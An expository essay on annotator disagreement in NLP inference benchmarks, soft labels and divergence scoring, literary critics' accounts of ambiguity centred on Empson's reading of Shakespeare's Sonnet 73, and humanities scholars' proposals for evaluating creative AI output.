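If disagreement came mostly from carelessness, it should average out as more people answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets. They showed each pair to 50 online raters, who used a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing raters whose answers rarely matched other people's or who gave too few usable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

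Ratings that differ only through noise should cluster around one point, like repeated measurements of the same table. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single bell curve to most of the ratings, and also a mixture that could use several curves, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had a single cluster, so one answer summarised them reasonably well. But 20% had a substantial second cluster, and the mixtures generally predicted the held-back ratings at least as well as the single curves, so the second group of readers was not an accident of who took part. In one such pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

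In a smaller experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when given more context, which counts against the objection that they disagree because isolated sentences leave too much out. The variance in ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.56 for full paragraphs. Most raters agreed, for example, that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but they split after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. Longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which could account for some of the increase, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the result exploratory.

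*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) replaced SNLI's first sentences, which come from photo captions, with the photographs themselves and had the same five people judge both versions. The study used 225 items that SNLI had labelled neutral, the type most sensitive to the change. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, with no clear change on average. A photograph can show whether a man is drinking coffee, but it also gives people new details to interpret differently.

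The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. When they split 3–2, most were still fairly sure of their answers, with an average rating of about 4.7, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous.

### Scoring a model against a distribution

If a divided vote is real information, a benchmark can keep it as a soft label, which gives a probability for each possible answer instead of one gold label. Nie and colleagues built the best-known dataset of this kind, ChaosNLI. They collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items from SNLI and MNLI, and for each of another 1,532 items from a test about explaining everyday events. Applicants for the SNLI and MNLI work first had to label five easy items correctly, and about 40% failed. The researchers also mixed in items with known answers and blocked anyone who got too many wrong.

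The new majority differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) points out that Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, so these items are not typical. The changes affect about 4% and 5% of the full sets from which the items came.

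A second group of 100 people also labeled a sample of the same items. On the MNLI sample, this group's majority label matched the first group's on 86% of items, but matched the original gold label on only 66%. Benchmarks usually score answers against the gold labels, so the second group's collective judgment would have looked mediocre.

The leading models of 2020 correctly answered about 90% of the items people agreed on most, and about 50% of those they agreed on least. Those figures are out of date, but they suggest that once models have solved the items on which people agree, further gains may come mostly from guessing which answer was more popular in a divided group.

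An invented example shows how a soft label changes the scoring. Suppose 100 readers label an item and split 55, 40 and 5.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Accuracy | Divergence from readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | | |
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | correct | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | correct | 0 |

Both models rate entailment as the most likely answer, so accuracy scores both as correct. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

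KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of readers who chose answer i, qᵢ is the probability the model gave it, and Σ means the sum over all the answers. For model A, the three terms are about −0.30, 0.92 and 0.08, which add up to 0.70 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the neutral answer, which 40 readers chose but model A gave a very low probability. Model B's probabilities match the readers' shares exactly, so each of its terms is zero.

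On this measure, though, a model that gave each answer a probability of one third, whatever the item, would score 0.25, much better than model A. On ChaosNLI's MNLI items, all nine models had a worse divergence than equal guessing, and DistilBERT had the best divergence of the nine but the lowest accuracy. A low divergence can therefore result more from generally spreading probability across answers than from predicting where readers differ, so it makes sense to report accuracy alongside it. The divergence also becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that even one reader chose. Partly for this reason, Nie and colleagues relied mainly on a related measure that stays between 0 and 1.

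### Can models recognise an ambiguous sentence?

A model could predict that readers will disagree about a sentence without knowing which readings they disagree over. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests whether models can identify the different readings. Its benchmark, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 inference items, about a third of them ambiguous. For each ambiguous item, annotators rewrote the sentence to make each reading clear. For instance, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" could become "I'm worried the cat was hit by a car" or "I'm sorry to share that the cat was hit by a car".

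When nine online workers labelled each ambiguous item in the usual way, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.12. It rose to 0.67 on the clearer versions. When Liu and colleagues listed possible readings, an average of 94% of the workers accepted every genuine one. Most people could see both meanings and had chosen one because the form required it, so a split vote on an ambiguous sentence doesn't have to mean that readers fall into two camps.

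Models did far worse. GPT-4, the best model at writing out the readings, succeeded on 32% of a sample of items, while the benchmark's own readings passed the same check 90% of the time. GPT-4 also gave contradictory answers for 76% of pairs of readings, accepting that the sentence might mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second. These results are for models from early 2023 and don't show what current models can do.

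More recently, Riedler and colleagues tested 13 open models that accept both text and images. With text alone, two matched the human majority on more than 90% of items. But across the models, uncertainty followed human uncertainty only weakly, and all were less accurate with photographs. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how the leading commercial models would do. It does confirm that a model can predict the majority well and still be a poor guide to when people will disagree.

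### Keeping each reader's labels

A soft label still merges the annotators into one group. If 40% of them call each of ten jokes offensive, those could be the same people every time or a different 40% for each joke. The ten soft labels would be identical in both cases, but only the first suggests that some annotators consistently apply a different standard.

Researchers who practice perspectivism keep each annotator's labels separate to study such patterns. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who argued that disagreement can reflect how people interpret an item. Later work includes jury learning (2022), which trains models on individual judgments without merging them. Plank asks dataset builders to publish individual labels, along with information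 about the annotators where they can do so responsibly. She also notes that most papers proposing ways to train on disagreement still test the result against a single gold label.

Learning with Disagreements, a series of public competitions that began in 2021, tests how well models predict disagreement among annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the soft label for each item, and the other was to predict how a particular annotator had labelled it. The table gives the errors on the second task, where 0 is perfect. The measures differ between datasets, so only figures within a row are comparable.

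| What annotators judged | Annotators | Lowest error | Error from always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic a reply is | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Whether a reply is ironic, in nine languages | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Systems did best on the last two datasets, in which the same four people had labelled the items and explained their answers. The top systems on those datasets used the explanations. On irony, only the winning team did significantly better than the simple guess.

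The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in its prompt and asked it to predict the next one. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, found nationality and ethnicity useful. Together, these results suggest that a person's earlier judgments usually predict their next one better than the groups they belong to.

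However, every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether any system could predict the judgments of new people, who will make up most of a deployed model's users.

### Is the variation worth keeping?

One objection is that much of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed VariErr to measure how much. Four annotators labelled 500 contested MNLI items, choosing one or more labels for each item and giving a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still stood by it.

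By this rule, 37.6% of the items had at least one error, so the objection is partly right. But removing the errors only lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. If every item had one right answer, the average would have fallen to about 1. Some of the rejected labels may not have been mistakes, since the annotators had read one another's reasons by then and could have changed their minds.

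Cost is a stronger objection to collecting many labels per item for training than for testing. Annotators for ChaosNLI earned up to 50 cents for ten labels, so its 464,500 labels cost at most about $23,000 in pay. At the same rate, collecting 100 labels for each of the more than 900,000 training items in SNLI and MNLI would cost about $4.5 million. Even with 100 labels per item, a share of 55% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

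A benchmark builder can also study disagreement with a few careful annotators instead of a large crowd. The four VariErr annotators spent about 41 hours each, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item. At the median speed of ChaosNLI's workers, 100 quick labels take about 17 to 22 minutes. About the same amount of work can therefore produce either a fairly good count of opinions or a few people's considered answers with reasons. Where several people have already labelled every test item, as in SNLI and MNLI, keeping their individual votes takes almost no extra work.

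The last objection is that a popular answer can be wrong. One VariErr passage says that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The sentence paired with it says that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction, then rejected that label on review. That was sensible, because the passage gives only the lowest price. Two of the other three annotators still accepted the label. A soft label based on their views would reward a model for making the same mistake.

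How much this disagreement matters depends on what the benchmark is for. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski quote an influential definition under which one text entails another if a typical human reader would infer from the first that the second is most likely true. By that standard, the popular answer is right almost by definition. On a physics exam, a misconception is wrong however many people share it. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) point out in *From annotation to reasoning* that a common interpretation can be badly argued and a rare one well supported.

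The standard for inference is less settled than the definition suggests. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 46 people who work in NLP about how clearly and consistently the field defines various tasks. Their ratings for natural language inference ran from 2 to 6 on a six-point scale.

### What the labels leave out

Model B in the invented example matches the readers perfectly, but its score doesn't show whether it could give any of their reasons. People can also have different reasons for the same label. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations that annotators gave for the caption and photo versions of an item. In 157 pairs, the annotator kept the label but changed the reason. A distribution over labels would not show these changes.

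The list of labels also limits what readers can express. VariErr's annotators could answer "I don't know" when none of the three labels seemed to fit, and they did so 331 times. Weber-Genzel and colleagues released these answers with the data but left them out of the second round, so nobody reviewed them.

A reader may think the film review sentence "You have never seen anything like it" is deliberately both praise and warning, but still has to mark it positive or negative. If every reader thought so and chose at random, the labels would split about evenly. They would split the same way if half the readers noticed only the praise and the other half only the warning, though a literary critic would see those as very different responses to the sentence.

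## What do literary critics mean by ambiguity, and why do they want it kept?

An annotator who sees two meanings in a sentence usually has to pick one. Literary critics are often interested in lines where that would be a mistake, because the effect depends on having several meanings at once. They call such lines ambiguous, though they use the word in different ways and disagree about what limits the meanings a text can have.

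### Empson and the ruined choirs

William Empson, an English poet and critic, made the term popular with *Seven Types of Ambiguity* (1930). In the revised edition, as quoted by his publisher, New Directions, he defined ambiguity as any verbal nuance that "gives room for alternative reactions to the same piece of language". Empson admitted that this could seem "stretched absurdly far", and he later restricted it to alternatives that are possible "without sheer misreading".

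His most famous example comes from Shakespeare's Sonnet 73, in which an ageing speaker compares himself to a tree in late autumn. Its boughs are "Bare ruin'd choirs, where late the sweet birds sang". A choir here is the part of a church where the singers sit. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540, and many of their churches fell into ruin.

In an essay for Slant Books, William Cain reprints the paragraph in which Empson lists reasons why the comparison works. The left column of the table gives those reasons, and the right column fills in the other half of the comparison, much of which Empson leaves to his readers.

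| The ruined choir | The tree, or the speaker's situation |
|---|---|
| People used to sing there | Birds used to sing there |
| The singers sat in a row | Birds perch along a bough |
| The seats were wooden, with carved knots | Branches are wooden and knotted |
| The building around it resembled a forest, with glass and paint like flowers and leaves | The tree had leaves in summer |
| Only grey walls remain | The winter sky is grey |
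| Choirboys have a cold, self-absorbed charm | The speaker loves someone who may be like that |
| Protestants destroyed the monasteries, and people feared the Puritans | The speaker, too, is losing something for good |

Empson says the line contains no pun or double grammar. A reader can accept every row of the table at once, and the ambiguity lies in "not knowing which of them to hold most clearly in mind".

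The reasons also affect one another. The singing and the woodwork make the comparison exact, and the history makes it more serious, because the monks never returned, while leaves and birds come back in spring. If the speaker had compared himself only to a tree, he would have suggested that he might recover. Later in the sonnet he compares himself to the end of a day and then to a dying fire, which won't relight once it has burned its fuel.

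The blog post *Seven Types of Ambiguity (1930)* (2026) gives examples of the other types. In the third type, a phrase has two unconnected meanings. Dryden's "praisèd peacock" may be one that people commonly praise or one that someone has just praised. In the seventh, the meanings contradict each other, as in Pope's "A mighty maze, but not without a plan", because a maze has a plan but seems to have none. The categories overlap, and few critics have adopted them. *Ambiguity and the Poets* (Cook, 2008) quotes Empson's editor, John Haffenden, who thought *Seven Types* offered less a method than "Empson's own methodised brilliance".

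### Four things that people call ambiguity

Cook also cites the philosopher Max Black, who complained in 1984 that critics had "inflated" the term "ambiguity" until it was useless. NLP papers have a similar problem because they often use the word for four different things.

| | What it is | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical ambiguity | A word has two or more separate senses | "Drunk gets nine months in violin case" | Knowing which sense the writer meant |
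| Vagueness | A word has one sense without a sharp boundary | Montreal is a city, but is Red Deer, Alberta, with 58,145 people in 1991? | A decision about where to draw the line |
| Indeterminacy | A word has one sense that leaves a detail open | "Cousin" can refer to a man or a woman | The missing fact |
| Plurality of interpretation | A text supports more than one well-argued account | In Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, the governess may see ghosts or imagine them | Perhaps nothing, though some arguments are better than others |

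The first three definitions and their examples come from a linguistics textbook, LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity*, which also explains how to tell lexical ambiguity from an unspecified detail. "John saw her duck, and so did Bill" can mean that both men saw a bird or that both saw a woman lower her head, but not that each saw something different, so "duck" has two senses. "John is my cousin, and so is Mary" is natural even though one is a man and the other a woman, so "cousin" has a single sense that leaves gender unspecified.

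People easily confuse ambiguity with a lack of specificity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "I ordered filet mignon", which doesn't specify whether the meat should arrive cooked. A diner who got it raw would protest that he didn't mean that, while a butcher's customer would be satisfied, but the sentence means the same thing in both places. The terms also vary. Cook, for example, uses "indeterminacy" for texts that allow an indefinite number of alternatives, whereas an ambiguity usually has two or three.

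Inference benchmarks mix these cases. The sentence about the cat and the car is lexically ambiguous, the burrito question depends on the vague boundary of "sandwich", and the caption about the woman with headphones is indeterminate. All three could produce the same split vote, but only the caption needs another fact about the scene. None is much like the ruined choirs, where a reader has no reason to choose one meaning.

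### What a paraphrase loses

Cleanth Brooks was one of the New Critics, a group of mostly American critics who focused more on the wording of poems than on their authors' lives. In *The Heresy of Paraphrase* (1947), he objected to treating a poem as a statement in attractive language. He compared "So wore the night" with "Thus night passed". A paraphrase captures only what the two have in common, which he called their lowest common denominator, and misses the slowness and weariness in "wore".

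The same thing happens with the sonnet's second line. An accurate paraphrase is "the tree has few yellow leaves or none". Shakespeare's order is "yellow leaves, or none, or few", which Cain compares to the movement of a person's eyes. We think we see leaves, then notice that they have gone, then find a few we had overlooked. The paraphrase gives the same information about the tree but leaves out this sequence.

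Brooks described a poem's structure as "a pattern of resolved stresses" and thought it had more in common with a play than with an argument. At the end of Sonnet 73, the speaker says his listener's love grows stronger because the speaker is close to death, which might be expected to weaken it. In Brooks's view, poets choose ambiguity because they want to give readers an experience, including its conflicts, and a plain statement can only describe an experience.

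He still thought that critics could use paraphrase as shorthand, provided they didn't mistake it for the poem. He also expected a poem's tensions to form a unity, so he was not arguing for unlimited meanings. In a 1957 history of criticism, which Cook quotes, he and William Wimsatt called the term "ambiguity" "perhaps not altogether happy", because it comes from the viewpoint of explanatory prose, where readers want only one meaning. They suggested "multiple implication" instead.

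### What readers add

Wolfgang Iser, a German theorist of reading, thought of a novel as a series of instructions for imagining a situation. The instructions are never complete, so readers have to connect them for themselves. Toker (1994) explains in *If Everything Else Fails, Read the Instructions* that in Iser's later work, a gap opens when something new doesn't fit what the reader has imagined so far.

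Iser's example is Squire Allworthy in Henry Fielding's *Tom Jones*. Fielding presents him as a perfect man, and then the hypocrite Blifil deceives him. Readers may first decide that a perfect man can't imagine anyone pretending to be good. But Allworthy's trust has disastrous results, so they have to reconsider, and may conclude that goodness also needs experience. Some omissions aren't gaps of this kind. Fielding skips whole years of his characters' lives, and Toker agrees with another critic that Fielding doesn't really expect readers to work out what happened in them.

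Umberto Eco's *The Open Work* (1962) discusses works that their creators deliberately leave for others to complete. Karlheinz Stockhausen's *Klavierstück XI* gives the pianist one large sheet with nineteen groups of notes to play in any order. Eco found similar openness in Kafka and Joyce, whose readers have to decide which connections to follow. He contrasted this with medieval allegory, in which a passage from the Bible could have four meanings but tradition had settled the kinds of meaning. That is closer to a test question with four correct answers. An open work has no such list, but it still has limits, because a pianist who ignores Stockhausen's notes is not playing his piece.

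Hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, deals with how readers arrive at meaning, and some scholars now apply it to evaluating AI. One of its central ideas is the hermeneutic circle, in which readers need to understand the whole of a text to understand its parts, and the parts to understand the whole (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hermeneutics*). Gadamer (1960), in *Truth and Method*, treats the circle as a description of ordinary reading. As soon as readers find some meaning in a text, they guess at the meaning of the whole, and they revise that guess as they read on. Two rival guesses may survive for a while. Readers must guard against "arbitrary fancies" by checking whether a guess holds up against the rest of the text.

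The opening of Milton's *Paradise Lost* shows the process on a small scale. The first line is "Of Mans First Disobedience, and the Fruit". Cook points out that a new reader may take "Fruit" to mean "result", until the next line begins "Of that Forbidden Tree" and shows that it means actual fruit. The first meaning still applies, because the poem is about the enormous results of eating that fruit.

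Gadamer uses "horizon" for everything that people can see from their own position in history. A modern visitor may know England's ruined abbeys as places for a picnic, but old people in Shakespeare's youth could remember the monks. A visitor who learns this will probably see both the sonnet and the abbeys differently, a change Gadamer calls a fusion of horizons. The visitor still knows what has happened since, and so doesn't become an Elizabethan. Gadamer therefore doubted that later readers understand a text better than earlier ones, writing that "we understand in a different way, if we understand at all".

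### Does the author set the limits, or do readers?

The American critic E. D. Hirsch thought this left no way to tell a good interpretation from a bad one. In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), he argued that a text means what its author meant by it. He called the text's relation to anything else, such as a later reader's life, its "significance", which can keep changing while the meaning stays the same.

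One of Hirsch's examples is a short poem by William Wordsworth about a dead girl who now turns with the earth, among "rocks, and stones, and trees". Brooks saw horror in this, because the girl has become an object. F. W. Bateson saw consolation, because she has joined the life of nature. Hirsch didn't think both could be right. He judged Bateson's reading more probable, since Wordsworth at that time believed rocks and trees were in some sense alive.

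Under Hirsch's rule, critics look for evidence such as letters, drafts and the author's other works. The rule allows for ambiguity when an author intends two meanings, but it is less useful when the author hadn't decided on a meaning. This seems to happen in Empson's fifth type of ambiguity, where writers seem to discover their idea as they write.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900—2002)* defends Gadamer against Hirsch by saying that Gadamer was describing what happens in all understanding, and never recommended that readers indulge their prejudices or denied that they should try to be objective. This fairly answers the charge that he thought any interpretation was acceptable, but it doesn't help a critic choose between Brooks and Bateson.

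Stanley Fish, another American critic, argued that the limits on interpretation come from interpretive communities, groups of people who have learned to read in similar ways. In *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980) he describes leaving a list of linguists' surnames on a blackboard and telling his next class, who were studying religious poetry, that it was a poem. The students interpreted it without difficulty, connecting "Jacobs" with Jacob's ladder and "Thorne" with the crown of thorns. Fish concluded that their training had made the list into a poem. In his view, a community's standards exclude most readings at any given time, but those standards can change, and a reading that looks absurd now may become respectable.

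The story shows how much trained readers can find in almost anything, but not that they were right to find it. The students' interpretation couldn't explain why those names were on the board. The names were there because the list was a reading assignment.

Another of Fish's objections to Iser was that readers don't all find gaps in the same places. People who believe that a truly good man can't suspect evil will see nothing odd in Allworthy's mistake. Toker replies that Iser had already considered this belief, and that such readers would still have to face the harm that follows from Allworthy's decisions.

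Most working critics take a position between Hirsch and Fish. They think a text can have many good interpretations, but some interpretations are wrong. Eco defended a version of this view in his later work. He thought critics often can't prove which interpretation is best, but can recognise a bad one when the rest of the text contradicts it.

### Which readings of the sonnet fail?

Grammar alone excludes some readings of Sonnet 73. The "ruined choirs" must be places, because the next word is "where", although the phrase by itself could mean bankrupt singers. The speaker also can't be describing his listener's old age, because Shakespeare uses the phrase "in me" in each of the first three quatrains, or groups of four lines.

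A poem's date can rule out other readings. A reader in 1941 could well have thought of churches bombed the year before, but Shakespeare can't have meant those. Hirsch would call the connection part of the poem's significance for that reader, and Gadamer would probably be more willing to count it as part of understanding the poem.

Empson's reading is historically possible, because the monasteries closed before Shakespeare was born in 1564 and he could have seen the ruins. But "late" means "recently", which suits birds that left in autumn better than monks who left about half a century earlier. Critics have long disputed the reading. According to EBSCO's *Seven Types of Ambiguity by William Empson*, Empson responded to dissent in a note to the 1953 edition. The columnist Dot Wordsworth (2013), in *Dot Wordsworth's week in words*, called him "no good at reading at all". The evidence supports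 treating the monasteries as an association that deepens the comparison, but not as the poem's hidden subject.

The original spelling allows a further reading. The 1609 edition has "quiers", which Cain explains as "quires", an old spelling of "choirs". A quire is also a set of folded sheets in a book, and "leaves" appears two lines earlier, so a reader might imagine a ruined book as well as a ruined church. The sonnet's other ten lines don't mention books or paper, so this reading is possible but slight. Some early reviewers of Empson similarly objected that he dwelt on the parts of a poem without considering the whole.

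The final line has two readings that are hard to separate. The speaker says that his listener will love more strongly "that" which the listener "must leave ere long". "That" could refer to the speaker, who will soon die, or to the listener's youth, which he will also have to give up. The first reading fits the poem's emphasis on the speaker's age. The second makes better sense of "leave", since we usually describe the dying man as the one who leaves. A critic may prefer one, but neither is a misreading.

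### When is ambiguity worth keeping?

Empson valued ambiguity partly because people are often divided. Someone who chose one course of action may have been almost ready to choose another. Empson says in *Seven Types*, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, that we can understand such people only "by bearing both possibilities in mind". A text that gave them one clear motive would be easier to follow but less accurate.

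Cook finds this kind of division in Elizabeth Bishop's poem "Chemin de Fer". A hermit screams, "Love should be put into action!" and an echo across a pond tries to confirm it. The end of "action" sounds like "shun", so the echo can be heard either as repeating his advice or as advice to shun love. Cook reads the echo as imitating a divided heart. An editor who replaced it with one definite word would remove the conflict.

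Ambiguity can also leave a difficult question open. Wallace Stevens wrote of "the malady of the quotidian", and Cook asks whether daily life causes the illness or the sufferer brings it to daily life. Stevens's "of" allows either reading, or some of both. A clearer preposition would commit him to one answer, which he may not have wanted to give.

These arguments justify particular ambiguities without making ambiguity a virtue in itself. Empson later accepted that not all poetry is ambiguous and said his method worked best on authors who had "some impulse or need for the process". He also warned that a critic's ingenuity could become a way to "escape from the consciousness of one's ignorance".

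A poet may simply be confused. In his poem to a skylark, Shelley compares the unseen bird to a "silver sphere" whose light fades at dawn. T. S. Eliot complained that Shelley had muddled different times of day. A. E. Housman replied that the sphere was the morning star. He argued that it couldn't be the moon, because a narrowing moon at dawn is a sickle and a full one stays visible until it sets. Yet Shelley compares the bird to the moon in the next stanza. Empson counted the passage as a fortunate confusion, but a reader could agree with his description and still think the verse would be better without the confusion.

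In practical writing, the case for one meaning is usually much stronger. Suppose a prescription reads "10 mg in two doses daily". It could mean two doses of 5 mg or two of 10 mg, which is twice as much. A nurse who notices both meanings can still give the patient only one of these amounts, so the prescriber has to rewrite the instruction.

Courts face the same need to act. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), Smith had offered to trade a gun for cocaine, and the law imposed an extra penalty for using a firearm in a drug crime. A majority of the Supreme Court held that trading a gun counts as using it. A critic could have left that question open, but the Court had to answer it because Smith's prison term depended on it.

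Ambiguity can also help the writer while leaving the reader uninformed. Cook imagines a letter of recommendation that tells a university it will be "fortunate indeed" if it can get Professor X to work for it. The referee avoids both a lie and an insult, but the hiring committee can't tell whether the letter praises Professor X or warns that Professor X doesn't work.

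## What do humanities scholars object to in benchmarking, and what do they propose instead?

Someone who builds a benchmark has to decide what counts as a good answer before any model sees the question, whereas a critic can leave the meaning of a line of Shakespeare open. Scholars of literature and culture have debated for several years whether creative writing can be judged by criteria set in advance. Some want tests that take more account of readers and context, while others doubt that any score can measure what makes a text worth reading.

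### What a player of AI Dungeon could judge

In December 2019, a student named Nick Walton released AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game in which the language model GPT-2 continued the story from whatever the player typed. It had 100,000 players within a week. In *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, Minh Hua and Rita Raley (2026) return to an argument they first made about the game in 2020. Raley teaches English at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Hua works at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

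They began by noting that automatic tests usually compare generated text with a reference. If a system has learned only from Shakespeare's sonnets, researchers can compare its poems with the originals. GPT-2 had learned from about eight million web pages, and AI Dungeon moved freely between genres, so there was no obvious text to compare its stories with. A score for the finished story would also leave out how the player and the model had produced it together.

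Players could undo a passage, rewrite it or store a fact for the game to use later. In one story Hua and Raley tried, the game wrote an inventor as a man. They changed "his" to "her" in one sentence, and the game later called the inventor "she" without further edits. Hua and Raley regarded such edits as a kind of evaluation, because players had to keep deciding what was wrong with the text and what they wanted instead. They argued that humanists should take part at this stage instead of waiting to judge the finished output like entries in a writing contest.

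An edit shows what one player disliked at one moment, and even many edits wouldn't tell us whether GPT-2 wrote better than another model. In 2020 Hua and Raley accepted this limit and offered play as a supplement to existing tests, but by 2026 they had become much more critical of those tests.

### Categories with a history

Meredith Martin, who studies poetry and directs Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, responds in *AI off the Rails* (2022) to a talk by Emily Bender. The talk was about the paper that compares general benchmarks to Grover's museum. Martin agrees with Bender and adds that the categories in a dataset have histories. For example, a "ballad" in the eighteenth century could be a song on a cheap printed sheet, but the word also covers "Open Arms", by the rock band Journey.

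Suppose a benchmark includes the question "Is 'Open Arms' a ballad?" The answer marked correct depends on which century's definition the annotators have in mind. Asking a hundred more people would show which definition is most common today, but a historian of printed songs needs a different one.

Martin borrows the word "capta" from the scholar Johanna Drucker for information that researchers capture because it fits the rules of their experiment. Martin would also ask whether a result helps answer a question that anyone outside machine learning cares about. Programs that classify mushrooms have become more accurate without making any difference to people who study mushrooms, apparently because researchers chose the task for its convenient dataset. Her objection is to badly chosen tests, so a benchmark that helped historians sort their printed ballads would meet her standard.

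In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025) make eight claims about how AI researchers should treat language and culture. They mention benchmarks only in passing, but several of the claims affect what a benchmark can test. One is that people make meaning from the words models produce. Bender and Koller had tied meaning to what a speaker intends. Klein and colleagues accept that a model's output has no intention behind it, but draw on literary theory to argue that readers can still find it meaningful. An evaluator would therefore have to study readers as well as outputs.

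They also distinguish culture as a group's way of life from culture as the works its members create. Tests often use the first sense and reduce it to nationality. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) examines 20 cultural benchmarks and identifies six recurring faults, including treating countries as cultures.

Klein and colleagues discuss *Constab Ballads* (1912), a book of poems by the Jamaican-American poet Claude McKay. They say a scholar of these poems has to read both standard English and McKay's version of a historical Jamaican dialect, and to know Caribbean history and how the book was first published. A model could answer every question in a quiz about Jamaican customs and still misread one of the poems.

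Klein and colleagues also advise AI researchers to stop looking for a "representative" dataset. As a general rule, this goes too far, since a sample can represent a well-defined population. The advice is more convincing about the past, because historians of slavery study many people whose own accounts nobody preserved, and a larger sample of the surviving documents can't recover those accounts. Klein and colleagues recommend describing whose perspectives a dataset contains, which a benchmark builder can do without giving up the benchmark.

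### Is a number the wrong format?

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) objects to relying on numbers at all, even those based on better categories, when the subject is what things mean to people. It uses a distinction made famous by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz between thin description, which records what people do, and thick description, which explains what it means to them in their circumstances.

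Their main example is the Kula ring, a system of exchange in the Trobriand Islands. Islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A list of the goods and their prices would make this look like bad business. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski explained that the objects were signs of achievement and social standing, much like a sports trophy, which nobody values for its practical use.

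Organisations prefer thin descriptions because they are easier to compare. A hospital can count how long patients stay, but it is harder to compare how an illness has changed their family lives. Kommers and colleagues recognise that several numbers together can preserve some context, and that plenty of prose is thin too. They propose that language models work with human experts to write thick descriptions in far greater quantities than scholars could manage alone.

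To make these descriptions usable, they suggest qualitative coding, a method from the social sciences. A researcher might write a paragraph about how people use punctuation when enraged, then score each social media post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it shows this pattern. A language model would write a coding scheme for each new situation, and people would check a sample of its scores.

Giving a mark from 0 to 3 brings back the kind of metric that Kommers and colleagues criticise. They say that all metrics eventually fail as stand-ins for what people care about. The coding scheme does at least define the mark, so people can dispute it, which they can't do with a bare star rating. But a manager who sees only the average mark will be no better informed than before. Kommers and colleagues recognise the related danger that their method could keep imposing one standard on everyone while making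 that standard harder to notice.

### Three challenges and three principles

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, apply similar ideas directly to benchmarks. The 38 authors include computer scientists and humanities scholars, Martin among them. They start by observing that people use AI to write letters, songs and poems. Competent songwriters given the same subject will write different songs, whereas competent people solving the same equation should get the same answer. Evaluating such work raises three challenges, which they take from hermeneutics.

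It calls the first challenge situatedness, the idea that a text's meaning depends on who reads it, when and where. A reader today brings different knowledge to *Huckleberry Finn* than a nineteenth-century American reader did. A model's answer also reflects some point of view, even if it sounds neutral, and an evaluator should say which one.

Plurality means that communities have different standards for interpreting and judging a work. What one group sees as bias may express another group's values. An evaluator who marks every answer by the same standard has chosen one community's standard over others, perhaps without noticing.

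Ambiguity can arise even for a single reader. NLP systems often have to work out whether "light" means brightness or low weight, and users need this for many tasks. But a poem that settled every such question would lose much of its interest. The paper adds Gadamer's view that meaning emerges from the interaction between a work and a reader's background, so no evaluator can list all the good readings in advance.

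The proposed remedy has three principles. Benchmarks should be iterative, covering exchanges over several turns and individual cases as well as averages. They should include people and test what a person and a model do together. They should also measure cultural context, meaning how and why an answer suits its setting.

### What would change in a test of elegies?

To see what following these principles would involve, suppose a benchmark asks each model for an elegy, a poem of mourning, and a language model grades the poems.

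| | Usual test | Test using the three principles |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Write an elegy for a fisherman." | Nora needs a poem to read at her grandfather's funeral. He fished for forty years and rarely talked about it. |
| Exchange | One poem | A draft, Nora's comments and a revision |
| Judges | A model judge | Nora, her grandmother and a critic who knows the history of elegies |
| Standard | The same marks for imagery, form and feeling every time | Whether the poem suits this family and this funeral, and why |
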